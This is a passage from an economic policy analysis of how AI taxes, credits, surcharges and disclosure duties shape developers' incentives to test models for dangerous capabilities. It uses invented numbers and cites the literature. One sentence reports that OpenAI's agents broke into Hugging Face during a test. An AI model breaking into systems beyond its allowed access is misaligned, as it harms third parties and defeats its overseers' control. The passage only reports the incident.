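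A token tax on sales to final consumers affects the developer's decision about testing like a levy on part of its revenue. If final consumers make up 40% of the sales that the developer would lose to an undetected danger, a 50% token tax makes the state bear 20% of the loss, and the value of evaluation falls from +20 to +10.4. A developer's internal test runs are not taxed because nobody buys the tokens. An outside evaluator that pays for access might owe the tax, depending on whether the law counts evaluators as businesses or final consumers. The amount would be small in a case like AISI's Zero Energy test, where a 10% tax on the median run, which cost $168, would be about $17.

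Faivre and Cen object that a token tax does not cover training and development. Korinek and Lockwood regard that as an advantage, because it leaves investment untaxed. The gap is serious if the purpose is to make developers pay for the danger they create. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when OpenAI wasn't selling their output to anyone, so a token tax would not have applied.

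### Computing power, including the power used for tests

Charges on computing power come in several forms. Faivre and Cen consider a sales tax on data-centre time and a tax on the electricity and water that data centres use. They report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with data centres' energy use in mind. Irwin and colleagues discuss a charge on each FLOP, a single calculation by a chip.

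None of these charges depends on sales, so the state doesn't share the losses from an undetected danger. But testing and repairing a model both take computing power, so the charge makes both more expensive. If computing is half the cost of each, a 50% charge raises the cost of the test from 20 to 25 and of the repair from 100 to 125. The value of evaluation falls to 0.08 × 475 − 25 = +13. A developer that can choose how thoroughly to test would find about 64% of dangers instead of 68%.

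The effect is modest because the charge does not cover specialists' time. It would be larger for elicitation that relies on thousands of long runs. The charge would also apply to safeguards introduced after a finding, such as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, which uses computing power for as long as the model is on sale.

The legal definition of what is charged determines how much testing the levy covers. A levy on training alone excludes ordinary test runs, which don't change the model, but covers fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that testers can use to bring out abilities a model doesn't show at first. If the levy starts at a certain total of training compute, a developer just below that threshold has even more reason to skip a fine-tuning test that would take it over. A levy on all computing time or electricity covers every test the law doesn't exempt.

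Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempting AI development from compute taxes to protect investment. That would exempt test runs, but also the training of dangerous models. Exempting only testing would require a workable way to distinguish it from training, but developers can use the same set of tasks for both, and a record of computing time might not show which took place. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to runs by approved outside evaluators, which would be easier to check but would leave most of the developer's own tests taxed.

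A government could go further and subsidise computing power for careful developers. In the economic model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023), subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes AI safer, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often do harm.

Computing power has one advantage over money as a base for the levy. Lawmakers already use training compute as a rough guide to how capable a model is, as Irwin and colleagues note of the EU's AI Act. A high charge might lead developers to train weaker models, which would lower both the probability of a danger (p) and the need to look for one. But compute is only a rough guide, and if engineers find a way to produce an equally capable model with half the calculations, the charge halves too.

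### Training data

Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training data in an entry for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence. Their formula is based on the amount and kind of data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). It includes parameters so that medical and genetic research, which often combines large datasets with small models, would be taxed very little. A threshold would exempt small projects.

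The intended rates are prohibitive. In one example, a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 45 terabytes of text, would owe $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of training it. Anyone who trained an existing model further would pay tax on the new data, so that developers couldn't avoid the tax by training in small steps.

Such a tax would apply to fine-tuning tests, but these use little data. It would affect evaluation mainly by making some repairs more expensive. Some dangers can be fixed with filters or a little more training, but if the only reliable repair is to start again with cleaner data, the developer owes the tax a second time. With a tax of 300, a repair that used to cost 100 costs 400, and the value of evaluation falls to 0.08 × 200 − 20 = −4, so the developer is better off not evaluating. Lawmakers could prevent this by waiving the tax when a developer retrains a model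 to remove a danger, if they could distinguish such retraining from an ordinary upgrade.

### Company shares

Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a publicly owned investment fund. Congress had not passed the bill as of July 2026, according to Faivre and Cen. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would collect contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. OpenAI has revived its chief executive Sam Altman's idea of an American Equity Fund, which would distribute gains from owning AI companies.

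If the state takes half of a company's shares, it bears half the cost of any later lost sales, repairs and tests. Evaluation is worth half as much to the other shareholders, +10 instead of +20, but a company run in their interest makes the same decision as before. The tax office doesn't have to decide which costs are deductible, and losses need no special rule because they lower the value of everyone's shares.

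If a company instead paid the tax in cash, based on its market value, the state would bear none of its later losses once it had paid, and its reason to test would return to +20. In either form, investors may suspect that a one-time levy will be repeated. Korinek and Lockwood note that a surprise tax on existing wealth looks efficient in theory but is impractical because of this fear. They look more favourably on public funds that use tax revenue to buy stakes in AI companies.

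### How far a credit restores testing

Besides allowing deductions, governments can offer a credit, which reduces the developer's bill directly, or a rebate, which pays cash even if the developer owes nothing.

The 50% levy on revenue reduced the value of one test to −4. If the developer could deduct the test's cost of 20 from the revenue on which it pays the levy, it would bear only 10 of that cost, and the test's value would rise to +6. A 25% credit for the cost would be worth 5 and would raise the value to +1. Either would be enough for the test to go ahead. The same credit would also be enough for the other test worth −4, where the developer paid no levy and could deal with a danger only by withholding the model.

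A credit helps less when a developer can choose how thoroughly to test. The table again assumes the 50% levy on revenue and uses the earlier formula for how spending raises the chance of finding a danger.

| Credit | Total spent on testing | Share of dangers found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50% |
| 25% | 6.5 | 57% |
| 60% | 10.8 | 68% |
| 96% | 44.5 | 90% |

A 60% credit brings testing back to where it would have been without the levy, and a 96% credit brings it to the level that is best for society. At 96%, the developer pays only four cents of each dollar spent on testing, so it has little reason to care whether the tests are useful.

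### The proposal for a 25% credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group, which lobbies on technology policy, wanted Congress to include the credit in the 2025 budget package. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings except for sensitive details, and maintain a public policy on how it manages severe risks. The credit would expire after ten years.

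One of the group's reasons is that OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model in 2024 to get it to market. Yet the eight kinds of research that would earn the credit include robustness, alignment, transparency, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, but not, by name, tests for dangerous capabilities. A tax office might accept such tests under "AI safety" or "AI governance", but a developer couldn't be sure of that when planning them.

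The size of the benefit is also unclear. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, explains the scheme for the same group with a hypothetical developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel treats a quarter of that, $10 million, as tax-exempt income. A true credit would cut the developer's tax bill by $10 million, but at the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, exempting $10 million of income cuts it by only $2.1 million, about 5% of the spending. Relief at that rate adds about 1 to the value of a test costing 20, too little to justify running a test worth −4.

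The rule about the previous year's spending keeps the state from paying for research that would have happened anyway, but it works poorly for evaluation. Suppose a developer that has never tested spends 20 on its first test and receives a credit of 5, which raises the test's value to the developer from −4 to +1. The next year it has a new model that needs the same test. Its spending hasn't risen, so it gets no credit and the value returns to −4. The developer could keep the credit by spending a dollar more each year if the credit applies to all qualifying spending, as in Haykel's example. A credit on only the increase would be worth almost nothing after the first year.

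### Eyal and Arbel's four measures

Eyal and Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, combine a credit with penalties. The scheme proposed by these two legal scholars at the University of Alabama has four parts:

- Tax relief for safety research, including tests of how well models withstand attacks, would lower the cost of testing.
- Credits for customers who buy AI products that meet safety standards would raise the sales of a developer that can show its product is safe.
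- Rising tax penalties for developers that fail to meet safety standards would raise the cost of leaving a danger in a model.
- The money from penalties would pay for public research on safety.

Unlike the other bases and reliefs, the penalties bring the developer's own losses closer to the harm the public suffers. Under the 50% levy on revenue, a penalty of 100 for releasing an undetected danger raises the value of evaluation from −4 to +4, and any penalty above 50 makes it positive. A penalty works only up to the amount the company can pay.

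Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier version of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026), explains that the penalties for a serious safety failure would include taking back earlier tax benefits. The published version keeps this idea and uses the recovered money for public safety work. Taking back only the safety credit would be a weak deterrent. A developer that claimed the credit for a test would lose it if the test missed a danger, but one that never tested would have no credit to lose. The threat would be stronger if the state could also take back the much larger tax relief that companies receive for ordinary research.

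### Relabelled research and tests that find nothing

Tax officials would have to decide which spending counts as safety spending. Narotzki reports that Eyal and Arbel acknowledge this is difficult but prefer to start with broad categories and refine them later, because they think waiting for perfect measures would favour work on capabilities. Their model is the American tax credit for drugs that treat rare diseases.

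Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, rejects the objection that developers would use the credit for capability research. He argues that they already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no sense, especially given the risk to their reputation. In his view, the credit is meant to influence where a rich company puts its next team of engineers. He mentions that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time, but the team received 1% to 2%.

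This answers a worry about diverted money, but developers can relabel work without diverting any. Customers want models that cope with unusual inputs, so a developer might spend 200 on that regardless of the tax law. If it describes the work as robustness research, a 25% credit pays it 50 and the public gets no additional testing. In the first year, the relabelled work would also count as an increase over the year before. Arbel himself notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, which makes the label easier to defend. He relies on audits and formal statements by the developer to limit the problem.

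Tests designed to find nothing are a different kind of abuse. A credit below 100% doesn't make them profitable, because the developer still bears part of the cost, but they become attractive when a clean result earns a separate reward. Faivre and Cen discuss one such reward, a lower tax for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, and warn that companies could satisfy the formal test while doing little to reduce the risk.

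In the basic model, suppose a developer that pays no levy on returns can win an exemption from some other tax, worth E, by testing its AI model and finding no danger. A thorough test is worth 20 to the developer even without the exemption and finds no danger 92% of the time, so it is worth 20 + 0.92E in total. A sham test that costs 1 and never finds anything is worth E − 1, which is more than the thorough test is worth once E exceeds about 262. Giving the same exemption to a developer that found a danger and repaired it would remove the sham test's advantage.

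### Developers that owe no tax

A credit against tax on profit is useless in the short run to a developer that makes no profit. Haykel suggests in a footnote that the state could pay such a developer the credit in cash, or let it transfer or trade the credit. A sale would bring in less than the credit's face value, because buyers want a discount. The 25% credit on a test costing 20 has a face value of 5, and the developer needs at least 4 from it, because the test is worth −4 to the developer without the credit. If buyers pay less than 80% of face value, the test doesn't go ahead.

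According to Compute Law Blog, current American law lets small start-ups set their research credit against payroll taxes instead, but that is little help to companies large enough to train frontier models. A levy on revenue would be another way around the problem, because a developer owes it even in a year of losses. The state could let the developer subtract the testing credit from the levy, and would need to pay out cash only if the credit exceeded the levy.

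## Whether developers disclose what they find

In the basic model, a developer repairs any danger it finds and doesn't have to tell anyone. But searching for dangers and disclosing them are separate decisions, and a developer may be willing to search only if it can keep the results private. The state can collect a levy on revenue or profit without knowing anything about a developer's AI systems. To charge more for dangerous systems, it has to learn which ones are dangerous, and much of that information comes from the developers who would pay.

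### When silence gives a developer away

A seller can't always hide bad news by saying nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why using boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, and the seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. They assume an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year.

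Suppose everyone knows that a developer has tested its model for biological and cyber capabilities, but its safety report covers only the biological ones. The argument implies that readers should assume the cyber results were as bad as they could be. A developer whose results were merely poor would therefore prefer to publish them.

The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information, can check what the seller says, and are suspicious enough of silence. Evaluation results are hard to check, since a low score may only mean that the testers made little effort. Grossman's answer for claims that nobody can check is a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product fails. A developer could make such a promise about its model, but it couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

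People also seem less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player held private information and could disclose it to another. Informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information had predicted this correctly.

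The buyer of a model with dangerous capabilities is often not the person at risk. A company that buys a model with strong hacking skills may want those skills, and the victim of an attack would be somebody else. The developer might therefore lose no sales by staying silent about the danger, and any pressure to disclose it would have to come from regulators, insurers or investors.

### When outsiders can't see who has tested

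Grossman assumes buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, drop that assumption. In their model, learning about a product's risk costs some firms more than others, and customers can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or hasn't learned the risk.

An invented example, again in millions of dollars, shows how much this helps developers hide bad results. There are 100 developers, and each has a 10% chance that its model is dangerous to its own customers, perhaps because it damages their systems. Half can run a perfectly reliable test at a cost of 20, and the other half don't have the staff to test. Customers would pay 1,000 for a model they know is safe and 400 for one they know is dangerous.

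Of the 50 developers that test, 45 get a clean result and publish it, while five find a danger and publish nothing. The 50 that can't test also publish nothing, and five of their models are dangerous. That makes 10 dangerous models among 55 silent developers, or 18%, so customers pay about 891 for a model whose developer has published nothing. A developer that knows its model is dangerous gets 891 by staying silent and 400 by disclosing the danger.

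The cover shrinks as testing becomes more common:

| Developers that test | Silent developers | Share of silent developers with a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 55 | 18% |
| 90 | 19 | 53% |
| 100 | 10 | 100% |

Grossman's result holds again when everyone tests. Requiring developers to reveal whether they have tested, but not what they found, would have much the same effect on those that have tested. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that a buyer can try to get this information by asking. If the law requires a truthful answer to "did you investigate and get bad news?", a right to stay silent does not help a seller conceal bad news.

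An ordinary levy on revenue slightly reduces what a developer loses by disclosing bad news. In the example, disclosure reduces the developer's revenue by 491. Under a 30% levy, the developer bears only 344 of that loss and the state bears the rest. Suppose the developer expects to pay an average of 400 in nondeductible fines if it hides the result. It would then disclose the danger under the levy but hide it otherwise.

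### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Suppose the law now requires developers to publish whatever they find, and they all obey. Customers can then infer that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they treat its model as having the ordinary 10% risk and pay 940. A developer that tests gets 1,000 nine times out of ten and 400 otherwise, which also averages 940. Since the test costs 20 and doesn't raise the average price, no developer runs it.

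Without a duty to disclose, a developer that tests gets 1,000 if the result is clean and 891 if it isn't, an average of 989. A developer that doesn't test gets 891. Testing is therefore worth 98 before subtracting its cost, partly because the developer can hide a bad result and partly because customers are suspicious of any developer that publishes nothing. The duty removes both reasons for testing.

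Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found an extreme version of this effect. In their model testing is free, and sellers always test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that any seller would have tested, since testing is free, so they take silence as a sign of bad results. When disclosure is mandatory, an honest seller stays silent only if it doesn't know its product's quality, so buyers no longer have reason to infer bad results from its silence.

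The effect is milder in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Under a duty to disclose, firms still gain from testing because they can set a better price once they know the risk, but they gain less than they would if they could keep the results secret, so fewer firms test. Letting firms keep results secret harms society by hiding bad news, but it also benefits society because more firms test and more good news comes out. Polinsky and Shavell show that either the harm or the benefit can be larger, and they couldn't find a simple condition that determines which.

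Their assumptions matter for AI. They assume that firms start with no private information about their own product's risk, that firms can prove their test results to customers, and that the harm falls on those customers. They also assume that a firm chooses how carefully to make its product before it learns how harmful the product is, so it can't use the results to make the product safer. An AI developer can remove a danger it finds in private, which makes the public safer even if the developer never discloses it. That strengthens the case for letting developers keep quiet if they remove the danger. When they can't remove it, silence also deprives hospitals and banks of the warning they would need to defend themselves.

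### Where the result fails

Less testing can be beneficial. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that a right to stay silent leads to too much information gathering, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. In the example of the 100 developers, the tests prevented no harm and only moved money between developers and customers. The 1,000 that 50 developers spent on them was therefore wasted, and a disclosure duty that ended the tests would have saved it.

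In Shavell's model, mandatory disclosure gives a seller the right incentive to look for information even when that information has a real use. Bar-Gill and Porat explain that this result depends on the seller having all the bargaining power, so that the price it receives reflects the information's full value. A developer can't charge a bank for an attack that its testing prevented, so it already tests less than is best for society, and a duty to disclose could reduce its testing further.

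A second exception, shown by Polinsky and Shavell, is that a duty to disclose makes no difference to testing under strict liability, where firms must pay for all the harm their products do, even if they weren't careless. Customers then know they will be fully compensated and stop caring about the risk. If firms are liable only for carelessness, they take the care the law demands, pay nothing, and have the same reason to avoid testing as before. AI developers are closer to this second case, even under strict liability, because limited liability means that victims of a large disaster won't receive full compensation.

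Bar-Gill and Porat weaken the case for a duty to disclose by considering sellers who have suspicions before they investigate. An owner who has lived in a house for ten years may suspect that there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could find out, but the owner would then have to tell buyers. If the damage is repairable, the houses that most need a survey are those whose owners have the strongest suspicions. These owners don't order one, because without a survey buyers can't tell their houses from better ones. Owners of sound houses order too many surveys, to show that their houses are sound. A developer that has seen its model do something alarming during training is in the same position as the worried owner, so under a duty to disclose, the models that most need a thorough test may not get one.

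Bar-Gill and Porat also examine a duty to disclose only after the sale. This discourages investigation less than a duty to disclose beforehand, and the buyer still learns about the water in time to deal with it. For AI, a similar delay could let a developer finish its repairs before it publishes, though users would be exposed in the meantime if it had already released the model.

Heavier penalties for silence don't necessarily increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller that has to pay damages to its buyers if it is caught hiding what it knows. In this model, raising the damages or the chance of getting caught makes the seller disclose less often. This can happen when buyers who expect compensation pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the state wouldn't have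 that side effect. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that the risk of lawsuits over hidden bad news crowds out the disclosure of good news, but concludes that stricter law may still be an efficient way to get information to investors.

All of this is theory, and deliberate ignorance is hard to observe. Polinsky and Shavell cite observers who suspect that disclosure duties discourage testing, and they model the consequences but don't measure how often this happens. Their real cases are about concealment. Liability for failing to disclose risks has been an issue in American lawsuits over medicines, medical devices, cars and tobacco, but these lawsuits depend on something the company allegedly knew, and a company that never ran the study has no document for a court to find. American drug rules have a similar gap. They require a written report of any finding in laboratory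 animals that suggests a significant risk to people, but a company that doesn't do the study has nothing to report.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, but they don't estimate the size of this risk. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level shows that a developer will sometimes publish a finding that could cost it money, though no surcharge depended on that finding.

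### A levy that rises with danger

A surcharge on dangerous models can raise a developer's tax bill when a test finds a dangerous capability. This is a drawback, even though the surcharge seems better than a levy that ignores danger.

In the first example of the basic model, the test costs 20 and has an 8% chance overall of finding a danger. A repair costs 100 and an undetected danger costs 600, so the test is worth 20. If the developer has to report every test and pay a surcharge of 300 on any danger that a test confirms, each find costs it 400 and avoids a loss of 600, a net saving of 200. The test is then worth 0.08 × 200 − 20 = −4, and the developer doesn't run it. The break-even surcharge is 250. A developer that can choose how thoroughly to test cuts its spending from 10.8 to 5 and finds half of all dangers instead of 68%, as it did under the 50% levy on revenue.

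If the developer could keep its results secret, it would still test, because it could repair what it found without paying the surcharge. The test would be worth +20, as before. The surcharge discourages testing only if the developer must disclose what it finds, but without that duty the surcharge raises no money from the developer's own findings.

The state could try to reverse the burden of proof by charging every developer 300 unless a test comes back clean. This has the same weakness as a tax exemption for clean results. A real test is worth 20 + 0.92 × 300 = 296 to the developer, while a test designed to find nothing is worth the full 300 if it costs nothing. The developer therefore prefers the empty test, so the charge produces test reports without encouraging developers to look for dangerous capabilities.

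How the surcharge treats repaired and missed dangers makes a large difference. The table assumes that the developer reports every test and that a test finding nothing is free.

| Who pays the surcharge of 300 | Value of a real test | Value of an empty test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +20 | 0 |
| A developer whose test finds a danger | −4 | 0 |
| A developer whose model proves dangerous, whether a test found the danger or missed it | +20 | 0 |
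| Everyone without a clean result | +296 | +300 |
| Everyone without a clean result or a confirmed repair | +320 | +300 |

Charging for missed dangers as well as found ones removes the penalty for looking, because the developer can no longer avoid the surcharge by not looking. This works only if missed dangers come to light while the developer can still pay, and a catastrophe may leave no company to charge. If the state can charge for only half of missed dangers, the value of the real test falls to +8, and the state would have to double the charge on missed dangers to restore it to +20.

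Developers also have more reason to run the real test if the tax office accepts a confirmed repair in place of a clean result. But repairs are difficult to confirm. OpenAI left Astra's hacking skills in place and added restrictions and monitoring, and a tax office would have to judge whether such a model still counts as dangerous.

### Compulsory tests combined with liability

Since developers may avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, the state could require them to test. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model an AI algorithm whose harm to others is highly uncertain. They find that neither compulsory testing alone nor a requirement for official approval leads to the best outcome. When tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability for harm comes close to the best outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm.

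In the earlier example where withholding the model was the only remedy, both liability and a compulsory test are needed. The model earns 1,000. An undetected danger does 5,000 of harm, but the developer pays only 1,200 in damages because that is all it has. Under liability alone, testing is worth −4 to the developer, so it doesn't test. A compulsory test alone would find the danger, but the developer would release the model anyway because it wouldn't have to pay damages. With both, the developer has to test, and if it finds a danger, it withholds the model, giving up 1,000 to avoid paying 1,200. The combination costs the developer 4 on average and is worth 300 to society.

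The margin is small, though. If the developer could lose no more than 900 in damages, it would release a model it knew to be dangerous, and someone would need the power to stop the release.

A later version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), recommends letting the regulator decide whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must first test it in a sandbox, a controlled trial. The regulator then uses the trial's results to allow a public release or order a withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the best outcome for society.

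The later version also explains why a Pigouvian tax, which charges an activity for the harm it does to others, falls short. Developers disagree about how risky their algorithms are, and the regulator can't observe what they believe. The same problem affects the surcharge. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 10% will buy the test for 20 without a surcharge. One that puts it at 3% expects to save only 12, and would test only if a missed danger cost it another 333. The state doesn't know which developer it is dealing with. A compulsory trial avoids the problem because it applies whatever the developer believes, but it works only if the trial reveals the danger, and a rare or well-hidden capability may not appear among a small group of users.

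### Setting a minimum standard for tests

A law that requires testing would also have to specify how good the test must be, because a compulsory test can still reveal little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who choose their own tests and can withhold the results. Simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market. A planner could raise the standard needed for a certificate, which would give buyers better information and reduce the money wasted on testing.

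A minimum standard of elicitation can't just be a required amount of spending, because a developer that spends more will find more dangers only if it uses the money to look for them. A developer facing a surcharge could meet a spending rule by running expensive tests for dangerous capabilities it expected the model to lack.

Rules that describe the test itself leave different gaps, because regulators can't foresee everything worth testing, even for simple products. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples from American product law. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but they don't have to test them for a heavier rider or test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

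An AI standard would also become outdated quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra completed every run of AISI's Zero Energy test, so if a rule named this test, the results could show that the next model was at least as capable, but not how much more capable.

### Letting somebody else do the looking

The empty-test problem arises because the developer chooses the test that determines its own levy. An outside evaluator has no reason to choose an empty test if it has no stake in the result and doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. Whether it depends on the developer is determined by who pays for the evaluation.

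A compulsory outside test also changes how the surcharge affects the developer's own testing. Suppose an evaluator will test the model before release and has an 80% chance of finding any danger that remains. The developer pays a surcharge of 300 for each danger the evaluator finds, but nothing for one it has already repaired. Without the surcharge, the developer would leave testing to the evaluator, because its own test, which costs 20, would be worth −12. With the surcharge, a danger costs the developer 100 if it finds the danger first and 400 if the evaluator does, so its own test is worth +7, or +4 if the two tests miss exactly the same dangers. The surcharge therefore makes the developer test when it is based on the evaluator's results, although it stopped the developer from testing when it was based on the developer's own results.

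The developer has some influence over the outside test, because it decides which version the evaluator sees and for how long. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access. If short access lowered the evaluator's chance of success from 80% to 20%, the developer's own test would be worth about +17, but only because the developer could no longer rely on the evaluator to catch dangers that drive customers away. If a danger harmed only outsiders, the developer would have little to fear from a weak evaluator.

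In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe a workshop they held for 22 experts on how to model the risks of AI. Participants wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators to be able to challenge those models with independent information. They also thought that an organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit it. The workshop didn't test whether these arrangements work.

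### Confidential reports and legal protection

A developer may fear publicity more than it fears the regulator. Kolt and colleagues propose giving governments the full report with the developer's name on it. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, without commercially sensitive details and sometimes without the name. Only developers that contributed reports would receive them, so that none could benefit from the others' reports while withholding its own findings. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might recognise a developer from the tests it describes, which seems likely because there are so few frontier companies.

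Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested passing reports through an independent third party. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which by their account was created because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. They also favoured sharing general insights widely but giving the details of dangerous scenarios only to trusted technical bodies.

A danger-based surcharge is hard to combine with confidential reporting. If the body that receives the report passes it to the tax office, the developer in the example still faces a surcharge of 300, and its test is still worth −4. If it keeps the report from the tax office, the test is worth +20 again, but the state can't use the report to set the levy. A state that wants candid reports would have to base the surcharge on something else, such as a compulsory outside test.

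Secrecy also doesn't protect a developer from the courts. The workshop participants asked what would happen to a developer, evaluator or government body that disclosed a risk before anyone had a defence against it. They suggested a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report in good faith from certain legal consequences, and warned that without one, people may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Jackson and colleagues recommend a safe harbour but leave its design to later research. Kolt and colleagues had proposed a similar one in 2024, based on safe harbours in environmental and financial regulation, together with penalties for false or careless reports.

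A safe harbour's effect on testing depends on which costs it covers. Suppose that reporting a danger would expose the developer in the first example to 300 in extra legal costs. Like the surcharge, these costs would lower the value of the test from +20 to −4. A safe harbour that covered them would restore it.

A safe harbour that also covered the harm itself would be dangerous. In the example where withholding the model is the only remedy, a developer that reported the danger would then owe nothing if it released the model. The test would be worth 0.08 × 1,200 − 20 = +76, so the developer would run it. If it found the danger, it would report it, release the model anyway and keep the 1,000.

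## Levies when developers compete

In the basic model, a developer that runs a test loses only what the test costs, but in a competitive market it may also lose its lead. Suppose the first developer to release a model earns 1,000 and the second earns 200, where the figures are again invented and in millions. Suppose also that the test from the first example, which was worth 20, delays the release and raises the developer's chance of coming second by three percentage points. The delay costs the developer 24 on average (3% of the 800 difference in earnings), so the value of the test falls to −4.

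A fully deductible levy on profit again leaves the decision unchanged. A 50% levy on revenue halves the expected loss from coming second, from 24 to 12, but it also lowers the value of the test from 20 to −4, so the net value of testing is −16. The rival makes the same calculation, and each developer has a reason to hurry if the other does.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The paper calls e enmity, but it can also represent the commercial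 gap between first and second place.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower holds back as long as overtaking isn't worth more, so the leader can afford a safety level of

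s = Δ/e

or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and a gap of 0.8, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 25%. If the gap were 0.4, it would be 50%. The leader wins in both cases, but a larger gap makes overtaking more tempting, so the leader has to take more risk to stay ahead.

The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. With two teams, a gap of 0.8 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 38% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 63% if each team knows only its own, and 59% if both teams know everything. Adding a third team when no capabilities are known raises the chance from 38% to 58%, which is one argument for limiting the number of licences.

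This matters for evaluation because a test for dangerous capabilities also shows how capable an AI system is. If the developer publishes the result, its rivals learn how far behind they are. But the theoretical model leaves out the main benefit of testing, which is that a developer can fix the problems it finds.

### Levies that narrow the gap

The table shows the two-team race with a lead of 0.2 under a 50% levy. The developer that finishes first earns 1,000, the other earns 200, and a disaster leaves both with nothing.

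| Levy of 50% | First place keeps | Second place keeps | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 25% |
| On all profit, spent on things the developers don't value | 500 | 100 | 25% |
| On profit above 200, spent the same way | 600 | 200 | 30% |
| On all profit, with the money shared equally between the two | 800 | 400 | 40% |

A levy on all profit halves the dollar gap between first and second place, but second place still earns a fifth as much as first, so the follower is just as willing to gamble. To make the follower less willing, the gap has to shrink relative to the prize. A levy on high profits does this by taxing only the winner, and sharing the money does it by giving the loser part of the winner's profit.

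Even a levy on all profit makes developers more careful if a disaster would cost them something that the levy doesn't reduce. Suppose a disaster would also cost each developer 300 in other assets. Without a levy, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 32.5%. The 50% levy raises it to 40%, because overtaking then earns the follower half as much but puts the same 300 at risk.

### The windfall clause

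O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060 gives away about $488 billion. The money would go to humanity broadly rather than to rival developers, because the proposal was meant to share the gains from AI, not to slow a race.

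Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to the race model. If the winner gives away a share τ of its prize, the gap e is multiplied by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

where w measures how little the developers value the donations. At w = 0 they value a donated dollar as much as one they keep, and at w = 1 they consider the donation as bad as a disaster. If w is 1, the fraction is also 1 and nothing changes, as with the levy on all profit in the table. Sharing the money equally between the two developers in the table is the same as a w of 0.4. The 50% levy then reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.5.

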